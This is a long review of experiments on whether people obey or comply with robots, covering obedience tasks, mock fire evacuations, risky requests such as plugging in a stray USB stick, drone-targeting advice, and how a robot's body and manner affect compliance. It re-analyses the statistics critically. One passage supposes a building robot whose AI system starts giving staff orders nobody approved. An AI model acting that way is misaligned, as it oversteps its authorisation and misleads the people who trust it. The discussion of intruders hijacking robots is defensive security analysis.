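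About half the participants had the human experimenter and half had the robot. The percentages match 12 of 14 people obeying the human and 6 of 13 obeying the robot, which are the smallest nearly equal groups that would produce them. With those numbers, the interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 65 percentage points. The human probably did have more authority than the robot, but the experiment can't show precisely how much more.

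Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, added robots with other bodies. Obedience rates were 38% for a disc-shaped robot like a robot vacuum cleaner and 50% for a machine resembling a computer server, which had lights and could make sounds. The rates for the human and the small humanoid were again 86% and 46%, so they appear to be the 2013 results rather than a replication. An earlier report on this work, Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young's *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, compared four kinds of robot authority with 32 participants in all. If the groups were equal, each had eight people, so 38% and 50% would be three and four people.

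The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or of whether people believed it was autonomous, but groups this small were unlikely to reveal one. The server, a box with lights, kept about half of the participants at work, so much of the obedience may have little to do with a robot's social presence. The experiment had no group that received the prods as on-screen messages and no group that received no prods, so it can't show how many people would have continued anyway.

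Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, repeated the file-renaming task in Poland with the larger humanoid Pepper. In this version, 75% of participants obeyed the human and 63% obeyed the robot. The researchers call the robot's rate "notably lower", while their university, SWPS, calls it slightly lower in a summary. With 40 people in each group, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. Researchers would need about 230 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference that large.

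The difference in the work was larger. Participants under the robot took an average of 82 seconds per file, compared with 23 under the human, and renamed an average of 224 files, compared with 355. These figures are hard to reconcile, because people working for the same time at 82 seconds per file would have renamed only about 100. A few people who did almost nothing under the robot probably raised the average time. The 37% drop in files renamed is the safer measure, and it suggests that some people counted as obedient because they stayed in their seats, but did less of the work the robot ordered.

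### Minutes of extra practice

In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring et al., 2021), participants practised finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images while a coach called Alex announced how many they had found. They could ask to move on to a test whenever they felt ready. The first four times they asked, the coach urged them to keep practising, however well they were doing. By the fourth time, it told them that their performance was sufficient but that it was "absolutely essential" to continue. The fifth request ended the session, and there was no test. The researchers measured obedience as the number of minutes between the first request and the fifth.

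In both studies, the coach was a person, a Nao or a modified Roomba vacuum cleaner. The second study added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall. The robots were programmed to respond to events in the task, with no hidden operator. The first study had 60 civilians, 20 for each kind of coach, and the second had 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, 20 to 27 for each.

| Coach | Civilians: extra minutes | Cadets: extra minutes |
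|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 | 27.6 |
| Nao | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| Modified Roomba | 9.8 | 11.4 |
| Baxter | – | 7.8 |

Both studies found that people persisted more than twice as long for the human as for any robot, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance. The civilian result may underestimate the gap, because the researchers excluded seven people who had not finished within an hour, and most of them may well have had the human coach. Cadets live under a strict chain of command, but they practised no longer for the robots than civilians did. Haring and colleagues had already published part of the cadet data in 2019, with averages of 27.6 minutes for the human, 9.7 for the Nao and 11.4 for the Roomba. Because these are largely the same cadets, the two papers together report two experiments, not three.

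This study also had no group without a coach. Participants had practised for about nine minutes before first asking to move on, and some would presumably have continued a little longer anyway, so the roughly ten extra minutes with a robot are an upper estimate of its influence. The difference between the robot and human coaches is more reliable, because everyone did the same task and heard the same prompts.

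### Embarrassing orders

In an experiment Isabelle Menne published in 2017, a Nao robot or a person told participants to do humiliating things, such as insulting whoever gave the orders or imitating an ape. Participants reported more shame after the experiment than before it. They also took longer to respond to the robot's commands than to the person's, another sign that a robot's orders can have less authority even when people follow them.

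Schneeberger and colleagues (2019) gave participants up to 18 increasingly embarrassing tasks, including galloping like a horse and putting a condom on a banana. About 45% completed all of them, whether the instructor was a virtual character or a human on a video call. Stress and shame were also similar. However, the virtual character was not a robot, and neither instructor was physically present. The results may have been similar because the video call weakened the human's advantage, rather than because people obey machines as readily as humans.

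### Why harm showed no gap and tedium did

Part of the surprising contrast between the shock and file-renaming experiments may not be real. People seemed as willing to hurt someone for a robot as for a professor, but much less willing to rename files for a robot than for a human. However, the shock experiment is compatible with a human advantage of up to 21 points, and the first file-renaming experiment with one of 4 to 65. In the Polish repetition, the advantage was 12 points. A true advantage of about 15 points would fit all three results.

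The shock experiment also had little room to show a difference between a human and a robot, a problem known as a *ceiling effect*. When nearly everyone obeys the human, a robot can hardly get more obedience, and it would have to get much less before a sample of 20 revealed the difference. Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues had already found 90% obedience to a human with the ten-switch procedure in *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* PsyPost's *People will follow harmful orders regardless of an authority figure's gender* reports that changing the sex of the participant or the learner generally makes no difference in such replications either. Perhaps none of these things matter, but the measure may also be insensitive, since it stays near 90% under so many conditions.

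In the radar experiment, 38 of the 40 civilians with a robot coach (95%) and all 20 with the human coach practised for at least some time after the first prompt. But those with the human coach did more than twice as much extra practice. Had the researchers recorded only whether people continued, and not for how long, they might have concluded that robots had the same authority as people.

The length of the task matters too, because a long one gives people more chances to quit. Giving ten shocks takes much less time than the 80-minute task in Manitoba. Suppose that each time participants try to quit, a human experimenter persuades 97% of them to continue and a robot persuades 86%. An experiment with 20 people in each group would rarely detect that difference after one attempt to quit. After five attempts, 86% (0.97<sup>5</sup>) would still be working for the human and 47% (0.86<sup>5</sup>)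 for the robot, almost exactly the rates in Manitoba. This model is too simple, because some people are more stubborn than others, and nobody has measured these probabilities. But it shows that a robot could be only slightly less persuasive each time and still lose far more people over 80 minutes.

In a laboratory, a harmful order is not necessarily harder to obey than a boring one. Participants may obey an order that seems harmful because they trust the university not to let a robot injure anyone, but that trust does not make a task like renaming files less tedious.

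### Whose authority is it?

The robots in these experiments had the backing of an institution. Participants signed consent forms, came to a laboratory and met the robot in a role that the researchers had given it. Haring and colleagues call this *delegated authority*, which a superior grants to a subordinate. When someone obeys such a robot, it is hard to tell whether they are obeying the robot itself or the researchers.

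Participants in Manitoba seem to have distinguished between the robot's authority and a person's. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that the researchers noticed authority could shift from the robot to a person. They had also told participants that the engineering department owned the robot and was testing it. This linked the robot to an institution, as a lab coat does for an actor, but it also suggested that the robot might not work properly, which may have weakened its authority. In the radar experiment, several participants complained that the coach's feedback was unhelpful. Haring and colleagues suggest that this undermined the robots' delegated authority, while ordinary social norms protected the human coach.

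Theories of obedience differ on how much the institution should matter. Milgram thought people enter an *agentic state*, in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's will and feel less responsible for the result. If so, people might obey a robot as readily as a professor, provided they see a responsible authority behind it. According to a rival theory, *engaged followership*, participants cooperate because they identify with the scientific project, which a robot could also represent. A third explanation is that people obey because they dread a face-to-face confrontation with the experimenter. This predicts less obedience to a robot, since refusing a machine should be less embarrassing than refusing a professor. The file-renaming and radar experiments fit this prediction, and the shock experiment is too imprecise to contradict it.

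Experiments with human experimenters give mixed evidence on whether the institution affects obedience. When Milgram moved the procedure from Yale to a run-down office, obedience fell from 65% to about 47%, though with 40 people in each version a drop of that size could be chance. *Doubting the power of prestige* (Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues, 2025) compared university and non-university settings, and a scientific purpose with a marketing one. Neither change significantly affected obedience, but the procedure stopped at 150 volts, and that ceiling may have hidden an effect. By contrast, *Meta-Milgram* found that the experimenter's legitimacy affected obedience across Milgram's own versions. *Participants go further for 'hard' science studies* (Young, 2024) describes research in which people were more willing to follow harmful instructions from teams they saw as doing "hard" science.

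The marketing version removed the university's prestige, but participants had still answered an invitation to a study and someone was plainly in charge, so it did not test orders from a stranger with no standing. The robot experiments did not test that case either, because none compared a robot that an institution had put in charge with an identical one that had no institutional backing. *Authoritative Robots*, a design project, aims to give a robot authority that people do not attribute to an outside person or organisation, but treats this as a goal not yet reached. Formal authority may not even be an advantage. University of Toronto Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* describes an experiment with 32 volunteers in which a robot in the role of a peer persuaded people better than one in charge.

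### A robot that nobody has put in charge

The obedience rates of 46%, 63% and 90% poorly predict how people would respond to an unknown robot at a door, because laboratory participants had agreed in advance to follow instructions and may have tried to do what they thought the experimenter wanted. A resident has made no such agreement and can walk past. Grzyb and Doliński cite an analysis of Milgram's versions which found that an average of 55% of people continued to the end when stopping meant openly confronting the experimenter, but only 11% when it did not. At the office in Ghent, eight of the 20 people whom Pepper asked for help avoided a confrontation by ignoring the robot.

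The clearest evidence that robots have less authority than people comes from tasks that went on for many minutes, whereas holding a door takes seconds. A robot that can't keep someone at a dull job for 80 minutes may still be nearly as good as a person at getting one small favour. The laboratory results don't establish this, but they give building managers no reason to assume that a robot's weaker authority will stop people from letting it in.

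An intruder's robot would probably gain little by giving stern orders. Grzyb and Doliński note that Milgram's first three prods generally worked, but the fourth, which told people they had no choice, always led to refusal. They think it failed partly because it contradicted the promise that participants could leave. A robot that told residents they must open the door would likewise be claiming a power they have no reason to believe it has. The Robot Grub disguise at Harvard avoided this problem by combining a polite request with the name of an invented company.

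The experiments much more closely resemble cases where a building's management has introduced the robot. A manager who tells staff that a new robot will give instructions on the night shift is doing what the experimenters did when they presented the Nao or the coach. If an outsider then hijacks that robot, or its AI system starts giving orders that nobody approved, the staff will still have the manager's instruction to listen to it.

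## Experiments with unsafe, odd or forbidden requests

An intruder using a robot would need people to do things they normally avoid, such as opening a sealed envelope or using an emergency exit. Several teams have had robots make such requests, and compliance has ranged from everyone to nobody. The danger of the act explains little of that range. It seems to matter more whether people understood the request and noticed that they had an alternative.

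### Orange juice, a USB stick and a sealed envelope

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) introduced people to a companion robot in a home and had it make several unusual requests, including one to pour orange juice on a plant. According to Washburn and colleagues, who review the experiment, 27 of the 40 participants poured the juice, and nobody gave the robot's authority as a reason. The 95% confidence interval for that proportion is 51% to 81%, so probably more than half of similar people would do the same.

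Salem and colleagues also found that people's willingness depended significantly on the task, for example on whether its effects could be undone. This matters for requests to hold a door open, because doing so feels easy to undo even though the robot is already inside when the door closes.

Wolfert and colleagues, the Ghent team that tested Pepper at an office entrance, also tried requests closer to what an attacker would want. They recruited four people in a public library and told them that the robot would help people train as office cleaners. Two of the chores on Pepper's list posed a security risk. One was to plug a stray USB stick into a computer, a common way to infect a machine, and the other was to open a sealed envelope and show the robot what was inside. All four people inserted the stick and three opened the envelope.

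The experiment had four participants, so its results show only that such compliance happens. The confidence interval for the USB stick starts at 40%, and the one for the envelope runs from 19% to 99%. Wolfert and colleagues warn that the robot may have acted as a proxy for the experimenter's authority. No group received the same chores from a person or on paper, so the experiment can't show whether the robot affected compliance. A trainee who finds an odd item on a list of duties will probably assume that whoever wrote the list had a reason for it.

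That flaw matters less for a hijacked robot that a manager has already put in charge of staff, but it makes the result a poor guide to whether people would obey a robot that came in from the street.

### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known result in this field comes from a mock fire, described in *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016). Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" lead volunteers, one at a time, to a conference room. While each volunteer read an article and completed a survey behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the volunteer had entered through, marked with exit signs,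 was in another direction.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 participants in its main experiment followed the robot. A few minutes earlier, the robot had led half of them into the wrong room and driven in circles. For the whole group, the lower bound of the confidence interval for the share who followed is 87%.

It is less clear that these 26 people made a mistake. There was smoke in the hallway they had used, and the robot was labelled as a guide for getting people out and pointed to a real exit. Gizmodo suggested participants might have thought it was programmed to choose the best way out. Following a fire warden under the same conditions would be sensible. The main experiment therefore shows that people readily follow such a robot, but it is weaker evidence that they trust it too much.

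The follow-up trials tested overtrust more directly. For several volunteers, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told them it had broken down. For others, during the emergency the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture in the way and no visible exit. Georgia Tech reports 42 volunteers in total, which leaves 16 for all the follow-ups.

*Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner et al., 2018) gives combined results for the same number of people. All 13 who had seen no failure followed the robot, and 27 of the 29 who had seen one "followed or stood by" it. Excluding the 13 of those 29 who were in the main experiment, 14 of the 16 people in the follow-ups followed or stood by the robot.

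Two people squeezed past the obstruction, Gizmodo reports, and most of those sent towards the dark room did not leave by the safe way they had come in. Standing by a robot that is pointing at a dark room could be as dangerous in a real fire as obeying it, though it isn't obedience. Washburn and colleagues later summarised this trial by saying that participants would not trust the robot, which is too strong. The 16 participants were spread over several kinds of failure, too few to give a useful compliance rate for any one kind.

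A later experiment with a larger sample produced nearly the same result as the main one. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning and had a robot offer to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. They tested 112 people, alone and in groups, and report that 95.28% followed the robot. That percentage matches 101 of 106, so they probably left a few people out of the calculation.

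In both experiments, the researchers endorsed the robot. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) describes the usual procedure, in which an experimenter introduces the participant to the robot, says it will guide them to their task, and leaves. By the time the alarm sounds, the participant has already followed the robot once on the experimenter's instructions.

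The near-universal following also comes from one line of research, since Alan Wagner worked on both experiments. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) mentions only one test of a physical evacuation robot by other researchers up to then. That robot got about 12% of evacuees to follow its guidance. Those researchers were studying crowds, where people can follow each other instead, but the gap between 12% and 95% is still a good reason not to treat either figure as the rate at which people follow robots in emergencies.

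Wagner also cautions that laboratory results may not carry over to real emergencies. They could overstate obedience, since real danger might make people look harder for an exit they know, or understate it, since danger might make people more pliable, which is how Wagner describes people in an evacuation.

### The emergency exit that nobody opened

The library experiment in Nevada seems to contradict these results. Washburn and colleagues had students follow a delivery robot to an emergency exit with an alarm, and no student opened it. Fourteen completed trials used the route to this door, but two ended when somebody opened it from the other side. If none of the students or groups in the other 12 would open it, the confidence interval for the share who would has an upper end of 26%, far below the rates in the smoke experiments.

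The robot only beeped. One student put the package on the ground and explained that an Amazon driver wouldn't open someone's door. Others left the door shut because they relied on the robot to signal if it should be opened. They waited for a full minute, and one of them said, "We were trusting the technology." In the two trials where the door opened from outside, the experimenter immediately drove the robot back to the start, and the students then wondered whether the robot's purpose had been to get the door opened.

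This result partly reflects how unclear the beep was, because people can't refuse a request they haven't recognised. A spoken request had made the robot's aim clear at another door, but the robot didn't make one at the emergency exit. Until someone tests a spoken request there, the experiment supports only the conclusion that people don't open an alarmed door on their own initiative when a robot stops in front of it.

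The private-looking common room on the same route provides better evidence of restraint. The students knew they had a package to deliver, and the door was open. Yet most of those working alone left unlabelled packages outside, and most went in when the packages carried an office holder's name. The label may have made them feel allowed in, or it may only have told them where the package should go. In either case, they were not simply following the robot.

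The experimenters also excluded ten sessions as invalid because the participant delivered no packages, although these participants had followed the robot to every stop and said the instructions were clear. This exclusion is a problem for a study of compliance because some of them may have chosen not to obey.

### Encouragement to take risks

A robot may also influence people without requesting a particular act. In *The Robot Made Me Do It*, Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues used a standard measure of risk-taking in which people inflate 30 balloons on a screen. Each press of the space bar added one penny to that balloon's winnings. Participants could bank the money at any point, but lost it if the balloon burst first.

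The researchers randomly assigned 180 psychology students to pump up balloons alone, beside a Pepper robot that gave the instructions and then kept quiet, or beside a Pepper that urged them on. The encouraging robot made remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?" if a student stopped before 50 pumps or burst a balloon. It followed a script with no hidden operator.

Students with the encouraging robot made 23% more pumps than students working alone, comparing medians, and burst 38% more balloons. The silent robot made almost no difference, so the robot's words mattered more than its presence. But nobody tested the same words on a screen or from a person.

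The extra risk that the robot encouraged paid off for the students. The program set each bursting point at random between 1 and 128 pumps. Someone who plans to stop after *k* pumps has a (128 − *k*)/128 chance of getting that far, so their expected winnings are *k*(128 − *k*)/128 pence. This is 23 pence for 30 pumps, 30 pence for 50, and a maximum of 32 pence for 64. The robot was mostly prodding students who had stopped too early, and those students earned about 20% more than students working alone. The experiment can't show whether they would have accepted the encouragement if it had cost them money.

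Hanoch and colleagues find the students' behavior after a balloon burst more worrying. Students working alone made about 19% fewer pumps on the next balloon than on the one before the burst. Students with the encouraging robot did not cut back, and the researchers suggest that its encouragement overrode what they had just experienced. However, students beside the silent robot did not reliably cut back either, so encouragement can't be the whole explanation.

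### Advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment with the highest stakes, though these were only simulated. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each place as holding enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot gave its own opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with participants at random half the time, whether or not they were right.

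When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment (135 people) and 67% of the time in the second (423 people, online). When it agreed, they almost never did. In the trials with disagreement, their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. They reversed the resulting decision to fire or not about as often as the identification.

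These effects are large, but they are responses to advice, not requests. Someone who holds a door for a robot is doing it a favor, whereas the drone operators were trying to identify a symbol and used the robot's answer as evidence. If a person is right with probability *h* and the robot, independently, with probability *r*, then when they disagree the chance that the robot is right is *r*(1 − *h*) / [*r*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *r*)]. This is more than half whenever *r* is greater than *h*, so anyone who thinks the robot is more accurate should switch to its answer.

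In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Since they believed the robot was better at the task, it was reasonable for them to change their answers, but that belief was mistaken. They had little chance to correct it, because the researchers had introduced the robot as a partner and never told participants which answers were right. But the robot had said that it could make mistakes, and it disagreed with them half the time, which might have made them suspicious.

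People did not defer blindly. Those who kept their answers had initially been more confident in them than those who switched (66 versus 49 on a 100-point scale in the first experiment). People were also more reluctant to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian".

People may also defer less to robots when the question is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, people with a robot adviser often doubted that it understood right and wrong. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. These are people's stated reasons, which can be wrong, and not a measure of how often they complied. If people do defer less on moral questions, a robot in a building might convince them more easily that a corridor is clear than that it is all right to break a rule.

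### Why participants went along

*Demand characteristics* are cues that lead participants to do what they think the experimenter wants. They threaten nearly every result in this section, because people who volunteer for a robot study will reasonably assume that they are supposed to go along with the robot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several explanations suggested by the Georgia Tech team, including that participants knew they were in no real danger, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Wagner et al. add that several participants explained away the risk as part of the study. People followed the robot whether or not they said the emergency had seemed realistic, but they gave these judgments afterwards, when they already knew how it had ended.

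Researchers can weaken these cues by making the request after the experiment has apparently finished, as Faber and colleagues did with their robotic table. Across both versions of the table, 32 of 44 students still picked up the tablet with its long questionnaire. Some cues remained, since the students were still in a laboratory waiting for their credits, and a questionnaire looks like research. The door studies at Harvard and Ghent avoided the problem because nobody there knew they were in an experiment, and a robot with no pretext still got in roughly four times in ten. So demand characteristics can't explain all compliance with robots. They may well explain the difference between four in ten and nearly everyone, but the requests were too different for the comparison to show this.

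A wish to please the experimenter can influence participants only if they can work out what the experimenter wants. This fits the library experiment, where willing volunteers stood in front of the exit for a minute because they didn't know what the robot wanted. A wish to please explains the orange juice experiment less well. If participants had only been trying to cooperate, it should have mattered little whether they could undo the result, but Salem and colleagues found that the kind of task did matter. The balloon experiment is the most open to this explanation, because the robot gave the instructions and asked participants why they had stopped, which made it fairly plain what the researchers hoped to see.

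Washburn and colleagues propose a different explanation, the *foot-in-the-door effect*, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. In a 1966 experiment they describe, researchers asked housewives to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to classify household products. Women who had answered a short telephone survey three days earlier were twice as likely to agree. Agreeing to join a robot study could likewise lead people to accept whatever the robot asks next.

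The library route was built on this idea. The robot stopped first at a public help desk, then at the private-looking room, and finally at the emergency exit. Compliance did not increase from stop to stop, but the unclear request at the last stop makes that hard to interpret. A proper test would compare people who had done the earlier favours with people who first met the robot at the last door, and none of these experiments did so. In the smoke experiments, everyone had already followed the robot once, so there was no comparison group. The door studies show that a robot can get people to comply without this technique, because it had asked those people for nothing beforehand.

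*Selective attention* is the failure to notice obvious things while concentrating on something else. In the classic demonstration, people counted the passes in a video of a basketball game, and only half noticed a man in a gorilla suit walk through it. Selective attention is the best explanation for part of the smoke result. Wagner et al. report that many participants never noticed the exit sign and focused almost entirely on the robot. They question whether following the robot counts as trust, since people who see only one way out haven't chosen it over another.

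Washburn and colleagues stopped a robot near an emergency exit and later asked people whether they had seen the exit. Half had, compared with nobody when the robot was a more engaging version. Selective attention would produce this pattern, but the study had only 26 valid trials across all conditions, so the difference could easily be chance.

Inattention can't explain the other results, though, because people who poured juice on a plant or opened a sealed envelope were looking straight at the thing they were told to misuse. It only partly explains the dark-room trial. Those participants might have missed a sign, but they had walked in through the other doorway a few minutes earlier and presumably remembered it.

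### When a robot's mistakes put people off

In computer simulations, many people stopped following a robot after it made a mistake. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) had people find their way out of two virtual mazes and asked before each one whether they wanted a robot guide. According to Wagner et al., the share choosing the robot fell by 50% after a single failure in a simulated emergency, and by 30% when only a cash bonus was at stake. These results led the Georgia Tech team to expect that people in the real building would ignore a robot that had driven in circles.

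The most recent experiment's results are consistent with those of the maze experiments. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (2026), Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues had 50 people talk and make joint decisions with Pepper. The robot sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted or pushed illogical suggestions. It gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some participants and stayed still with others. Its errors reduced people's trust in it and its influence on their decisions, whether or not it was expressive.

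The researchers also recorded brain activity with a sensor worn on the forehead and measured oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding. Oxytocin rose when an expressive robot broke the rules of conversation, and the people with the highest levels trusted the robot least and took its advice least often. Ayaz and colleagues conclude that oxytocin levels reflected suspicion. This correlation doesn't show that oxytocin made anyone suspicious, but it suggests that a lifelike manner doesn't protect a robot from distrust when it behaves badly.

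| Experiment | The robot's mistake | Trust people reported | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual mazes (Wagner et al.) | Guided badly in the first maze | Fell | Chose the robot 30% to 50% less often |
| Joint decisions (Ayaz and colleagues) | Interrupted, gave illogical advice | Fell | Took its advice less |
| Home robot (Salem and colleagues) | Moved and spoke faultily | Fell | Complied about as often |
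| Mock fire (Wagner et al.) | Went to the wrong room, drove in circles | Most said following it meant they trusted it | All 13 in the main experiment followed |
| Library (Washburn and colleagues) | Bumped against the emergency exit | Not measured | All three took it for a malfunction and left the door shut |

Part of the disagreement may come from small samples. If Salem and colleagues split their 40 participants evenly between the faulty and the working robot, the margin of error for the difference in juice-pouring would be about 29 percentage points. In the mock fire, compliance by 13 out of 13 participants is compatible with a true rate as low as 75%. Both results rule out a collapse in compliance but not a moderate drop.

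Danger is another possible reason. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people who feel threatened hand responsibility over to the robot, which would explain why people abandoned a faulty guide in a harmless simulation but followed one through smoke. The maze results are evidence against this, because a failure put people off more when the scenario involved an emergency than when it involved a bonus. But an emergency on a screen doesn't frighten anyone very much, so the results weaken the explanation without ruling it out.

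The timing of the robots' errors fits more of the results. The bump against the library door happened during the request, and Pepper's illogical suggestions were the advice people had to judge. The Georgia Tech team wrote that the only way they found to stop people from following the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it. By contrast, the wrong turns on the way to the conference room happened before the alarm rang, and people may have thought them irrelevant to whether the robot knew the exits.

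The maze experiments don't fit this pattern, since the robot's failure there was also in the past. But the maze software asked people outright whether they wanted the robot's help, whereas participants in the smoke experiment opened a door and found the robot already pointing. Wagner et al. suspect that many of them did not realise they had a choice. People may take a robot's bad record into account only when something makes them stop and consider it. Holbrook and colleagues cite related evidence from a meal-planning task, in which measures that made people think analytically reduced their overtrust in AI advice. No one has tried such measures with a robot that points the way, and this explanation could easily be wrong because it was fitted to five experiments after the fact.

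Of the five experiments, the one in a home raises the most concern about hijacked robots. Participants with the faulty robot noticed its faults and rated it as less reliable, but they poured the orange juice about as often as the other participants. Postnikoff had expected people to question a robot that behaved out of character.

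## How the robot's body, manner and claimed authority change compliance

People who deploy a robot can choose its size, its voice and the role it claims. Researchers have varied these features one at a time to see which affect whether people comply. Most of the experiments are small, and several contradict what research on human persuaders would suggest.

### In the room or on a screen

In one experiment, a humanoid robot directed people to move books around, either in person or over a live video feed. Both groups greeted it and cooperated with its ordinary requests. But people were more likely to follow its request to put books in the bin if it was in the room with them. Those in the room also kept a greater distance from it. Making its gestures easier to interpret on the video did not remove the difference, so people watching the screen probably hadn't just misread where it was pointing.

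Physical presence therefore affected compliance with the request people had most reason to question, and it has also affected how people respond to more ordinary advice. In another experiment, people who heard health advice from a robot in the room were more likely to choose a healthy snack than people who heard the same advice from a robot on video or an on-screen character.

A recent meta-analysis seems at first to conflict with these findings. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, by Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, pooled the results of 34 studies that compared physical robots with robots on screens or in virtual reality. It found no significant difference in how human or socially present the robot seemed or in how engaged people were, and concluded that virtual robots are a workable substitute in research.

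However, Esterwood and colleagues did not analyse compliance, and each of their three results rests on only nine to eleven studies, most of them small. For engagement, the confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0, so a moderate effect is possible, and results varied between studies by more than chance would explain. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis in which physical robots did better on objective measures but not on subjective ones. If that is right, people may describe the two kinds of robot similarly but still do more for the one that is physically present. Experiments that use videos or pictures would then underestimate how often people grant an odd request from a robot at a door.

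### Height

Faber and colleagues found that students complied more with a short robot than with a tall one, although tall people tend to be more persuasive than short ones. They used the service table that brought students a 300-question form, built from stackable modules so that they could change its height and nothing else. Students who met the 95-centimetre version answered 132.9 questions on average, and those who met the 132-centimetre version answered 80.6. The taller table also made students more uncomfortable (2.74 against 1.87 on a nine-point scale). Students tended to call the short one "cute" or "nice" and the tall one "weird" or "scary".

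The evidence for this effect is weak. The researchers report p = 0.05 for the number of questions, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.052, just above the usual threshold. Each group had only 22 students. They all sat in armchairs, so the tall table probably stood above their eye level, whereas an adult standing at a door would look down on either version.

Earlier research reviewed by Faber and colleagues is also mixed. One experiment found that people preferred talking to a robot that didn't reach their eye level. Another found that people speaking remotely through a telepresence robot had less authority when the robot was shorter than the person they were talking to. An intruder who speaks through a small robot might therefore seem less threatening but also less authoritative. When it had no delivery to make, the knee-high robot at Harvard got in about as often as the taller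 one in Ghent. The two studies differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of height, but they give guards no reason to worry only about large robots.

### Human-likeness and manner

Making a robot look more human seems to have little effect on whether people do what it asks. The literature review in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) lists four studies that varied how humanlike a robot was and found no significant effect on compliance. The file-renaming and radar experiments also found no clear difference between humanoids and other machines.

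An experiment in which a robot acted as a security guard at a building exit doesn't show that human-likeness affected compliance, though McClurg cites it as evidence that it did. People who obeyed the guard rated its behaviour 2.74 out of 5 for human-likeness, and people who disobeyed rated it 2.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30).

The evidence that a robot's manner matters is somewhat better. Faber and colleagues describe an experiment in which people responded earlier and faster to a robot's request to evacuate when its movements expressed nervousness and fear. In another, people were more willing to donate money when the robot's gaze and facial expressions followed human social norms. Results for tone of voice are less consistent. According to McClurg, two studies found no difference between playful and factual speech, while a third found that people complied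 more when the robot's tone matched the seriousness of the task. In one experiment, men complied more often with a robot that had a female voice, but the voice did not affect women's compliance.

These findings suggest that matching a robot's behaviour to its request increases compliance more than giving it a human shape. Acting afraid, for example, suits an evacuation but would be strange during a delivery. Young (2021) warns in *Danger! This robot may be trying to manipulate you* that robots designed to be human-like can be dangerously persuasive. So far the evidence supports this concern more for human-like behaviour than for human-like bodies.

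### Claims of authority

Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney tested a robot guard by putting a PR2, a large robot with two arms, in front of a building's main exit on two Sunday afternoons. It told people who approached, "This exit is closed, please use the other exit." The other exit was 30 metres away. The robot tracked people's faces and responded to them without a hidden operator. The researchers did not recruit participants in advance, so that people would not feel they were obeying a scientist. People could still go around the robot, press the door button and leave.

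In the first version, the robot held a sign saying that the exit was closed and kept its arms still. Of 37 people, 29 (78%) went to the other exit. In the second version, it had no sign, but it spread its arms and raised its body if somebody kept coming. People found this more aggressive, and 29 of 48 (60%) obeyed. The researchers had expected the gestures to increase obedience. The drop of 18 percentage points could be due to chance (95% confidence interval about −2 to +35 points) or to the missing sign. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that threatening gestures increase obedience, but it doesn't prove that they reduce it.

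The researchers suggest that people obeyed because they trusted the robot, not because it intimidated them. They point out that people who obeyed the gesturing robot gave higher ratings for how safe they felt (2.92 against 2.33, p = 0.06). But a 5 on this scale meant "extremely unsafe", so some people may have given a high rating because the robot frightened them. The ratings therefore don't show whether people obeyed out of trust or intimidation.

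The 60% does not show how much authority the robot had, either. The study did not compare the robot with a sign alone, and many people will walk 30 metres to avoid a door they believe is closed. The robot also stood between people and the button. Obeying it meant leaving a door alone, whereas a robot trying to get in needs people to open one.

*Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2021) tested authority more directly and found that a Pepper robot was more persuasive as a helper than as the experimenter. Pepper tried to persuade 32 people to change their answers in difficult attention and memory tasks. For half of them, Pepper was the experimenter and no human was in the room. For the other half, Saunderson was the experimenter and introduced Pepper as a helper.

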